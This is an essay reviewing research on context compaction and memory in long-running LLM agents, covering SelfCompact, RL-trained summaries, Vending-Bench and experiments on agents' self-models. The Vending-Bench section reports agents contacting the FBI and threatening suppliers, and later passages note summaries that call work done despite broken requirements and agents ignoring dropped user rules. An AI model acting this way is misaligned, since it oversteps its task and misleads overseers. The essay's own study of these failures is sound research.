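The timing of compaction matters most in work that leaves no files behind. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a web search whose answer is "Medusa mushroom". The agent had to establish four facts: the mushroom belongs to the genus *Agaricus*, a researcher called Bon named it in 1983, one clue leads to the 1981 film *Clash of the Titans*, and another leads to the film's effects artist, Ray Harryhausen. The agent had verified all four when a summary, scheduled after every two rounds of searching, erased them. It then guessed "Morel Mushroom". Without any compaction, the agent used up its budget on unproductive reasoning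 and gave no answer. When it compacted just after verifying each fact, it kept all four and answered correctly.

Bad timing can't fully explain this failure, because a good summary would have included the four facts whenever the model wrote it. But a model may more easily recognise that a fact is worth keeping just after checking it than while combining it with others.

### Letting the model choose the moment

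In June 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced SelfCompact, a harness that lets the model decide when to compact. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the harness adds a short list of criteria, called a rubric, to the context. It measures the intervals in tokens for maths problems and in tool calls for searches.
2. The model checks the criteria against its recent work and has to quote evidence from it. It should compact if it has finished a subtask or is close to an answer, and carry on if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck.
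3. If the model decides to carry on, the harness removes the rubric and the reply, so the context is as it was before.
4. If it decides to compact, it writes a summary, and the harness restarts it with the original question and that summary.

The researchers tested this with three open models on three sets of search questions, using 150 from each. They compared it with running until the window was full and with three methods that acted when the context reached 30% of the window. The table gives the average share of correct answers and the cost per question.

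| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Summarise at 30% | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
| Delete the whole history at 30% | 38.2%, $0.03 | 57.5%, $0.04 | 52.1%, $0.09 |
| Keep only the last three turns at 30% | 41.2%, $0.04 | 59.6%, $0.06 | 55.4%, $0.10 |
| Model chooses, with the rubric | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

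Letting the model choose when to summarize scored between 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points higher than summarizing on a schedule. Scheduled summaries did no better than keeping only the last three turns, so on these tasks a summary written at an arbitrary moment seems to have helped very little. Deleting everything also beat running without compaction, which shows how much a long, cluttered context can hurt performance.

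According to its abstract, SelfCompact matches or beats scheduled summaries "at a fraction of the token cost", but the paper's results for searches don't support this. In those, SelfCompact cost about half as much as running without compaction, but more than scheduled summaries with two of the three models. The paper also doesn't compare it with summarising when the context window is nearly full, as most products do.

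On competition maths, four Qwen models had average scores 1.5 to 7.2 points higher when they chose when to compact, using SelfCompact, than when they compacted on a schedule with similar numbers of tokens. The gains over no compaction were larger, up to 18.1 points on one set of problems, but the runs without compaction had only 16,000 tokens for thinking, compared with 29,000 to 93,000 for SelfCompact.

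The models needed the rubric because they could apply a description of a good moment to compact but couldn't reliably come up with one. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any time, without criteria, its average search score was 41.0%, about the same as with scheduled summaries. One of the maths models also did no better without the rubric than with scheduled summaries. Some models called the tool at unhelpful moments, and others hardly used it.

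It's less clear how much of the improvement came from better timing and how much from more frequent compaction, because models using the rubric usually compacted well before they had filled 30% of the window. Testing a schedule with the same average interval between compactions as the rubric would have separated the two effects, at least for searches. The benefit was largest on the hardest questions, where SelfCompact beat the 30% schedule by 5 to 20 points, while the methods did about equally well on easy questions.

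Better timing could bring further gains. In one maths test, the researchers tracked the model's answers through 12 scheduled summaries. Answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so about 40% of these changes were for the worse. If the harness had skipped the summary whenever the current answer was right, the score would have been 52.9%, compared with 41.4% for the plain schedule and 45.5% for SelfCompact. No real agent could follow that policy, because it requires knowing the right answer.

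All of these models were open, and none was among the strongest. The paper acknowledges that frontier models may recognise a good moment to summarise without a rubric. It doesn't test coding, where a badly timed summary probably does less damage because the files preserve much of the work.

### Rewarding a summary for the work that follows

A rubric helps an agent choose the moment, but the agent still has to predict what the next instance will need. Developers can train this skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs from successful attempts more likely.

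Training usually treats an attempt as one continuous context. If the harness compacts the history during training, an attempt becomes a chain of segments,

τ = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_K)

in which some segments contain work on the task and others contain summaries. The same model writes both, and the final score R(τ) applies to all of them. If the agent finishes the task after a compaction, the training makes the summary more likely along with the actions. If it fails because the summary left out a file name, that summary becomes less likely. Nobody has to specify what a good summary contains.

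Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer in this way. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) compares Composer's summaries with those from a carefully written prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to keep, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needs little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, Composer's summaries halved the error caused by compaction, whether the harness compacted at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

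The improvement in the overall score may be small. Aigazine reports scores of 47.9 for the trained summaries and 46.7 for the prompt at the 80,000-token setting. If training recovered half of the loss from compaction, a run with no loss would score about 49.1, so there was little to recover. The reduction in summary length is much clearer.

One summary shows what Composer had learned to keep. The task was to make the video game *Doom* run on a simulated processor, which took an early version of the model 170 turns. The model reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary listed the goal, the location of each important file, and the errors so far with their fixes. It also included the reason the next instance shouldn't remove certain labels from the finished program, and a warning that one of the agent's own changes to the simulator could hide bugs. The game still didn't produce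 any images, and the summary included this problem along with suggestions for where to look for the cause.

### What CompactionRL added

Li, Hou and colleagues describe such training in more detail and test its parts separately. Their harness compacts the context when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, up to three times per task. The model then continues from its summary and its two most recent turns.

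Giving every segment the same final score creates a problem. A simple calculation treats the score as if it arrived at the end of each segment, so a summary written early in the task gets as much credit as one written just before the end. The researchers correct for this with

Â = (γλ)ᴺ × A

Here A measures how much better the attempt went than a second model had predicted at that point, and N is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments. The constants γ and λ control how quickly credit fades with distance, and γ was 1 in the experiments. If λ were 0.99995, a summary followed by 20,000 more tokens would get about 37% of the uncorrected credit. Without this correction, the larger model's success rate on software repairs fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

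They also gave every token equal weight in training, because weighting every segment equally would have made tasks with many compactions count for more than tasks with few. Without equal token weighting, the rate fell to 60.0%, almost the same as before training.

The table shows the main results. The harness used compaction in every test, and the figures are success rates.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, repairs | GLM-4.7-Flash, command line | GLM-4.5-Air, repairs | GLM-4.5-Air, command line |
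|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the gain on software repairs came from practice at working from summaries. Rewarding the summaries as well added only 1.5 to 1.9 points there, which could be chance, but it added 4.5 to 7.8 points on the command-line tasks.

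Training without compaction raised the smaller model's score in a single context from 47.3% to 52.5%, but made the model slightly worse at working with compaction. In this kind of training, an attempt ends when the context is full, which creates pressure to finish quickly. The larger model used fewer tool calls after training without compaction than after training with it, and its reasoning per turn became shorter as training went on. Similar pressure could have produced the context anxiety in Sonnet 4.5, but no public evidence shows that it did.

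Rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, while unrewarded ones got shorter. This is consistent with Composer's short summaries, because Cursor compared those with the output of a long prompt, not with Composer's summaries before training. In both cases, training seems to have favoured details that helped with the next steps.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 of the repair tasks on a scale of 0 to 5. Summaries by the model trained with compaction averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for a model trained without it. The scores differed most for preserving requirements (4.00 compared with 3.67) and only slightly for preserving failed approaches (3.48 compared with 3.38). In one task, the model trained without compaction listed a database failure as current although a later test had succeeded, and the agent kept trying to fix it. In its summary of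 the same task, the model trained with compaction recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged it, so the agent could repair the file and finish.

The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, used this method in its training.

### What the score leaves out

This training rewards a summary only through the task's score, so it doesn't directly encourage the agent to keep a rule that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a user forbids changes to the billing code, but the scoring program only runs the tests. A summary that omits the rule then gets the same reward as one that includes it, even if the agent goes on to edit the billing code.

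The higher grade for requirements doesn't show that user rules would survive. In a software repair, many requirements affect whether the tests pass, so keeping them raises the model's score. CompactionRL's harness also shows the model the original task each time it asks for a summary, which protects a rule stated there but not one that a user adds later. Even after the training, weaker summaries sometimes described the work as done because the tests passed, although the work still broke an explicit requirement.

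Developers could subtract points whenever the agent breaks a rule, but this may be a weak signal, because agents often don't break the rules that their summaries omit. In the ProgramBench runs, violations were only about 0.3 percentage points more common after a summary had dropped a rule. If a violation reduced the score from 1 to 0, dropping the rule would lower the average score by about 0.003. If omitting a file name reduced the chance of success by ten percentage points, the average score would fall by 0.1, over 30 times as much. Training tasks that tempt the agent to break the rule soon after a compaction would make the average penalty for dropping it much larger.

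The final score is also a crude measure of any single summary. An agent with a poor summary may still succeed by rereading its files, and one with a good summary may fail for other reasons. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and often on further compactions, and proposes an additional signal that evaluates each compaction directly. Li, Hou and colleagues chose not to score summaries separately because handwritten criteria might miss the details that matter for the next steps. User rules, though, are fairly simple to check directly, since the developer knows which rules the task contained and can test whether each one is still in the summary.

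## What the failures show about an agent's model of itself

An agent's self-model is its representation of what it is and can do. Its stated self-model is what it says about itself, for example that it will lose the current conversation at the next reset. Its behavioural self-model is what its actions imply. An agent that writes down a supplier's address and later looks it up acts as if it forgets. If it fills a file with notes but never opens it, it acts as if it remembers, even if it says otherwise. The two self-models can differ because training can make a model write better summaries without changing what it says about its own memory.

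An agent's statements alone are weak evidence of how it models itself, because a model can repeat a description of itself that it learned in training or read in its prompt. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described agents that run a real shop in San Francisco for his company, Andon Labs. Just before the talk, the company copied the agents with their history and let the copies continue in a simulation. When Petersson asked the copies whether they were in a simulation, they replied that they ran a real shop. That answer matched their history but was no longer true. An instance that describes its past from a summary depends on its context in the same way.

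### The argument in four steps

The case that agents have a poor model of their own memory runs as follows:

1. After a reset, an agent has only its weights, its notes and the environment.
2. An agent that represented this correctly would write for a reader without its context, mark its doubts and record what it had checked.
3. Agents often don't do this.
4. So their self-model is deficient.

The first step is close to the truth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as "memory-less between calls". But the same weights run in many harnesses, and "I will still know this tomorrow" can be true in one and false in another. A model can't learn in training what it will remember in every harness, so the harness has to supply that information. If it doesn't, an agent's wrong expectations may be due to missing information.

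The second step assumes too much, because an agent that knows exactly when its context will disappear and how many tokens it can pass on still has to guess which details will matter. Knowing more about their own memory wouldn't have helped the compactors that mistook the yacht's name for spam. Good notes don't prove an accurate self-model either, since a prompt can specify exactly what to write.

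The third step applies to many models, but less to recent ones. Claude Fable 5 copied its rule about ledges through dozens of compactions in Pokémon FireRed, and Cursor's Composer left its next instance a warning about a risky change it had made.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "self-model" means. If it means the behaviour, the fourth step of the argument only repeats the third. If it means a representation inside the model that causes the behaviour, the notes alone don't establish the conclusion, because other causes could produce the same notes.

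### Breakdowns in Vending-Bench

A rival explanation is that agents misread their situation even when they have the information they need. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had nine models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It found suppliers on the web, ordered by email and told a second agent to stock the machine. The model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so the harness gave it three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a set of labelled entries and a database searchable by meaning. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

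Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once. But it sold nothing in one of its five runs, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date. It told the second agent to stock the goods and got an error because they came later that day. Waiting would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and spent the rest of the run threatening the supplier with legal action.

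The delivery emails were recent, so lost memory doesn't explain these first mistakes. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an email it had already seen, worked out that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson also compared when sales stopped with when the 30,000 tokens were full. The table gives the average for each model.

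| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the memory was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't by itself explain the decline, which is reasonable. In their abstract, they also suggest that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns, but the figures can't show this. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled and the harness had begun dropping old messages. If forgetting caused trouble, the trouble could start weeks later, when an important message happened to drop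 out.

The correlation also depends on a single model, rising to 0.81 when Gemini 2.0 Pro is excluded. The higher correlation isn't good evidence for forgetting either, because an agent that does little each day tends to reach a later date on both measures.

Changing the size of the memory tests more directly whether forgetting was the main problem. GPT-4o mini ran the business with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, and did worse with more. If forgetting had been its main problem, more history should have helped. The test used one weak model with five runs per setting, but the result fits other evidence that a longer context can make a model less accurate.

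The same runs give some evidence about behavioural self-models. GPT-4o mini used its note tools about equally often at all three context sizes, although an agent that sees only 10,000 tokens has much more reason to take notes. To adjust its note-taking, it would have had to know how much of its context it would keep.

Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never read any of it back. The human player, by contrast, saved suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Sonnet doesn't seem to have expected to need its summaries. Still, each one stayed in the recent history for a while, and Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing it may have helped the model reason.

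Later versions of the test don't isolate memory any better. According to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*, the test simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and scores agents by their final bank balance. In Petersson's 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He links Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's decision to remove some training in business skills. Fable 5 had gained more from notes than Opus 4.8 did in Slay the Spire, so the ranking measures more than skill with notes. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger test of the same kind, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

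### Other causes of bad notes

Unavoidable information loss explains only some omissions. Most of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out all three ProgramBench rules, and lack of space can't be the reason, because the rules would fit in a few dozen words.

When a model's notes to itself leave out needed facts or present guesses as settled, the cause could be weak summarising skill. In CompAct-Bench, the twelve compactors made the same mistakes when summarising another agent's work for that agent to use. None summarised its own work or continued from its own summary, so a false belief about its own memory can't explain the mistakes. These faults in a model's notes to itself are therefore weak evidence about its self-model.

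The skill also seems to depend on the task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Opus 5 wrote the best summaries for searches and coding, but on workspace tasks the agent did better with Gemini 3.8 Flash's summaries (56% compared with 40%). The tests included few workspace tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

Agents may also have learned from people to leave things out of their notes. Most of the text that models learn from was written by people with lasting memories. A person can write "try the other door" in a note to herself because she will remember which door she meant. A model that imitates such notes will leave out what its next instance needs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. An obvious objection is that models also learn from laboratory records, commit messages and hospital handover notes, which people write for readers who weren't there.

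The habit explanation, even if right, doesn't fully rule out the argument about self-models. If a model can write a good handover for a colleague but writes to its next instance as though that instance will remember, its behavioural self-model is wrong, and the habit would explain why.

Finally, a model may know something and not act on it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own abilities, reports that leading models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but that this knowledge often doesn't change what they do. In one study it covers, a model's internal activity contained useful information about when to use a tool that the model's decisions didn't fully reflect. Researchers trained a small program to read that activity and used its output to improve the decisions.

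Andon Labs saw a similar gap in a radio station run by an agent. A listener requested a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the company replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Gemini 3.5 Flash played the song in about half the trials. In some of those trials, it noted the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning before playing it. An agent could likewise have an accurate stated self-model but a poor behavioural one if it correctly says that it will forget something and then doesn't write it down.

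### Can a model predict what it will forget?

A direct test would be to ask an agent, just before a compaction, which facts it will still have afterwards, and then check its answer. The closest published studies measure something else.

Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, asked three OpenAI models to rate the memorability of 45 confusing sentences, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." They compared the ratings with how well 78 people recognised the sentences in a later test. People's own ratings predicted what they would recognise, while the models' ratings showed no clear link to what people recognised. The models were rating how memorable the sentences would be for people, although *Metacognition in LLMs* presents this as a test of whether models can predict their own memory.

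The result is also not decisive. When each sentence followed a related one, the estimated link between rating and recognition was 0.167 for people and 0.045 for GPT-4o. The 95% range for GPT-4o ran from −0.159 to 0.248, which includes the human figure. The people also had an advantage because they were predicting their own memory.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can identify which words they generated. Six open models were given pairs of words in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied it, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a series of pairs, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's.

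Part of this gap came from a tendency to answer "the user". Without feedback on their answers, the models correctly attributed 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's, an average of 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

The finding matters for compaction because a model that mistakes its own words for the user's can treat its own guess as an instruction. Something similar happened in the CompAct-Bench search, where the agent's phrase "gold rush town" became part of the task. But the experiment tested whether fairly small models could tell who wrote a word, not whether they would forget it or how far they would trust it.

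*Knowing the Store* (2026) comes closer to the situation of an agent with notes. It distinguishes two judgments an agent has to make before it looks anything up. One is whether its stored records cover a question at all. The other is whether they include something that rules out an answer. For example, if a user plans a Saturday hike and later cancels it, an agent that finds the plan but never looks for a cancellation will answer from the outdated plan. The paper studies only how accurate these judgments are, not whether better ones would change what the agent does.

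### The comparison with amnesia

Viewers of Claude Plays Pokémon have compared the agent to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form lasting new memories but keeps many old ones. The model's weights are like the old memories, and its notes are like a diary the person might keep. The comparison explains well why one false note can do so much damage.

The comparison with amnesia fails in other respects. The patient known as H.M. improved over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. An agent with fixed weights can't gain a skill this way. But it may have hours of text available word for word, until a compaction removes most of it at once.

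Forgetting is different from not knowing that one forgets. Some people with amnesia understand their condition well and organise their lives around written reminders. Others are unaware of it and confidently invent details to fill the gaps, which doctors call confabulation. Comparing agents to people with amnesia therefore shows that severe forgetting is compatible with a good self-model, but it can't settle whether agents have a poor one.

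### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They mention four features that make this plausible, and agents' notes have them to different degrees.

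Otto uses his notebook constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. Sonnet's diary in Vending-Bench fails this condition because Sonnet never reread it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge base in Pokémon meets it only in part, since the harness put the notes in every prompt but the model used them erratically. Opus 4.5 came much closer to meeting it.

**The information is easy to get.** Notes that the harness inserts into each prompt meet this condition. A full transcript on disk doesn't clearly meet it, because the agent may have to search a file too long to read.

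Otto automatically trusts what he reads in his notebook, which works because the notebook is reliable. Opus 4.5 mostly trusted its notes automatically too, even when they were wrong. Clark and Chalmers make automatic trust a condition for notes to count as memory, which conflicts with good practice for an agent whose notes are often wrong. If checking a note before a high-stakes action stops it from counting as memory, then a careful agent has less memory in their sense than a careless one.

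Otto consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. We can ask whether an earlier instance of the agent accepted a recorded claim without settling whether language models do anything consciously. Often none did, because a compactor may have restated a guess as fact or a different model may have written the summary. Clark and Chalmers doubted that this last condition was necessary.

By these standards, there is a fair case for counting Opus 4.5's notes as part of its memory and almost no case for counting Sonnet's diary. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) takes a stricter view, describing what products call memory as retrieval rather than retention, because the software feeds stored text back into the prompt and nothing becomes a lasting part of the system. Clark and Chalmers would reply that the information's function matters, not its location.

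If an agent's notes are part of its memory, an accurate self-model has to include them. In that case, when Opus 4.6 deleted its note about floor switches, it was doing something closer to erasing what it knew than to tidying its files.

### Embedded agency

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) deals with a more general version of the problem: how an agent can reason well about a world that it is part of. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside her world. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his mind. Emmy is smaller than her world, consists of the same material and can change herself. This gives her four kinds of difficulty:

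- She has to choose actions without a clear boundary between herself and the world.
- She has to model a world that is bigger than she is and includes her.
- She has to rely on successors, including her own future self, to pursue her goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this robust delegation.
- She has to keep her own parts from working against one another.

A reset is a form of delegation, but it differs from the case that most concerns Demski and Garrabrant, in which an agent creates a successor more capable than itself. That agent can't predict its successor's reasoning and needs some other ground for trusting it. After a reset, the next instance has the same weights but less information. The earlier instance could in principle predict how the next one will reason, but it is harder to predict what the next one will need to know.

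The second difficulty fits more closely, because a summary is smaller than the history it describes. An agent also has to understand how its own actions shaped its records. When Andon Labs asked an agent running a café in Stockholm to justify its opening hours, the agent said they were ideal because there had been no sales at other times. It had the complete sales record but overlooked that it had never opened the café at those times.

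We can separate this problem from ordinary engineering faults by asking whether a change to the harness would fix a failure without the agent understanding itself any better. Often it would, as when pinning a rule stopped the violations in one experiment, or when the automatic map spared Gemini from having to record where it had been. By this test, most failures in long-running agents look like engineering faults, even though they occur in agents that are part of their world.

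Some of the problem remains because a harness can pin only what somebody has recognised as important, and an agent that can edit its notes can damage its own memory. Demski and Garrabrant's case of a more capable successor may also become common as developers hand long jobs to newer models. For example, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 as manager of the Stockholm café, though people made that choice, not Gemini.

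### Whether agents need a new kind of memory

Some viewers of the Pokémon streams think that agents will stay badly limited until models can retain what they learn while they work, for example by updating their weights. *The Narrative Continuity Test* likewise concludes that current designs can't sustain continuity.

Much of the recent progress came without any new memory mechanism. Opus 4.7 finished the game that its predecessors had failed to finish, using fixed weights and written notes. Reinforcement learning improved summaries by changing the weights before the task, not during it. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) trained models to manage their own context with tools, including one for deleting passages they no longer need. These models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than standard ones on questions about long chats. New memory mechanisms are therefore not necessary for long tasks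 in general.

Weight updates during a task might still help with skills that require practice. An agent that gets better at reading a difficult map can pass on only what it can write down or save as an image. Better vision also contributed to Opus 4.7's win, so the win doesn't show that notes are enough for everything. Weights also have finite capacity, so learning during a task wouldn't remove the basic limit. People with normal memories still misjudge what they will remember.

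*What to Keep, What to Forget* describes MemGPT, a system that treats the context window like a computer's working memory and an outside store like its disk, moving text between them as needed. Such a store helps only if the agent knows enough about its own memory to realise that the store contains something relevant.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment on how agents read notes would give an agent the same notes in every run, some of them false, after a real reset. The harness would label the notes as the agent's own in half the runs and as a different model's in the other half. If the agent checked the notes less often when they were labeled as its own, its trust would depend on who it believed had written them.

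Experiments should vary who actually wrote the notes separately from who the label says wrote them, because a model may find its own wording convincing even when it isn't told who wrote the notes. They should also present the notes sometimes as the model's earlier message and sometimes as a file, since Khullar and colleagues found that this kind of framing affected models' judgment more than an explicit label did.

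A second experiment would test how agents write notes. Researchers would stop an agent partway through a task and ask for notes under three conditions: it will lose its history, it will keep its history, or another agent will take over without the history. Fresh instances would then continue the task from each set of notes, without knowing which condition produced them.

| Result | Likely explanation |
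|---|---|
| Notes for another agent work better than notes for itself after a loss | It can write for a stranger but doesn't treat its next instance as one |
| Notes for both readers work equally badly | Weak summarising skill, or details that nobody could have predicted |
| Notes are the same whether it expects to lose or keep its history | What it was told about its memory doesn't affect what it writes |
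| Notes for both readers are complete, but the next instance still fails | Poor reading of the notes, vision or reasoning |

The last row needs a further check. Researchers could save a Pokémon game at the entrance to Victory Road and give the agent a perfect set of notes written by a person. If the agent still got stuck, its memory wouldn't be the main cause. Replacing the screenshots with an accurate text description would then test whether the problem was vision or reasoning.

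A third experiment would measure prediction. Before a compaction, the agent would say for each of several facts whether the next instance will be able to state it. Simply counting correct predictions would be misleading. In CompAct-Bench, about 69% of the necessary items survived, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 69% of the time without knowing anything about itself. A better measure is

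D = P(predicts survival | fact survives) − P(predicts survival | fact is lost)

which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect predictor. A different model should make the same predictions from the same history. If it did equally well, the agent would be relying on general knowledge about summaries and not on any special knowledge of itself. The researchers could then let the agent save a few facts to a file. If it correctly predicted which facts it would lose but saved others of no greater use, its knowledge wouldn't be reaching its actions.

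Andon Labs' method of copying a real deployment and continuing it in simulation would suit all three experiments, because researchers could repeat the same moment many times with different notes. The experiments would need more than the 25 trials per model that the company used for the radio request. If an agent checks its notes about half the time, two groups of 25 runs can easily differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance. With 200 runs per group, that margin falls to about 10 points.
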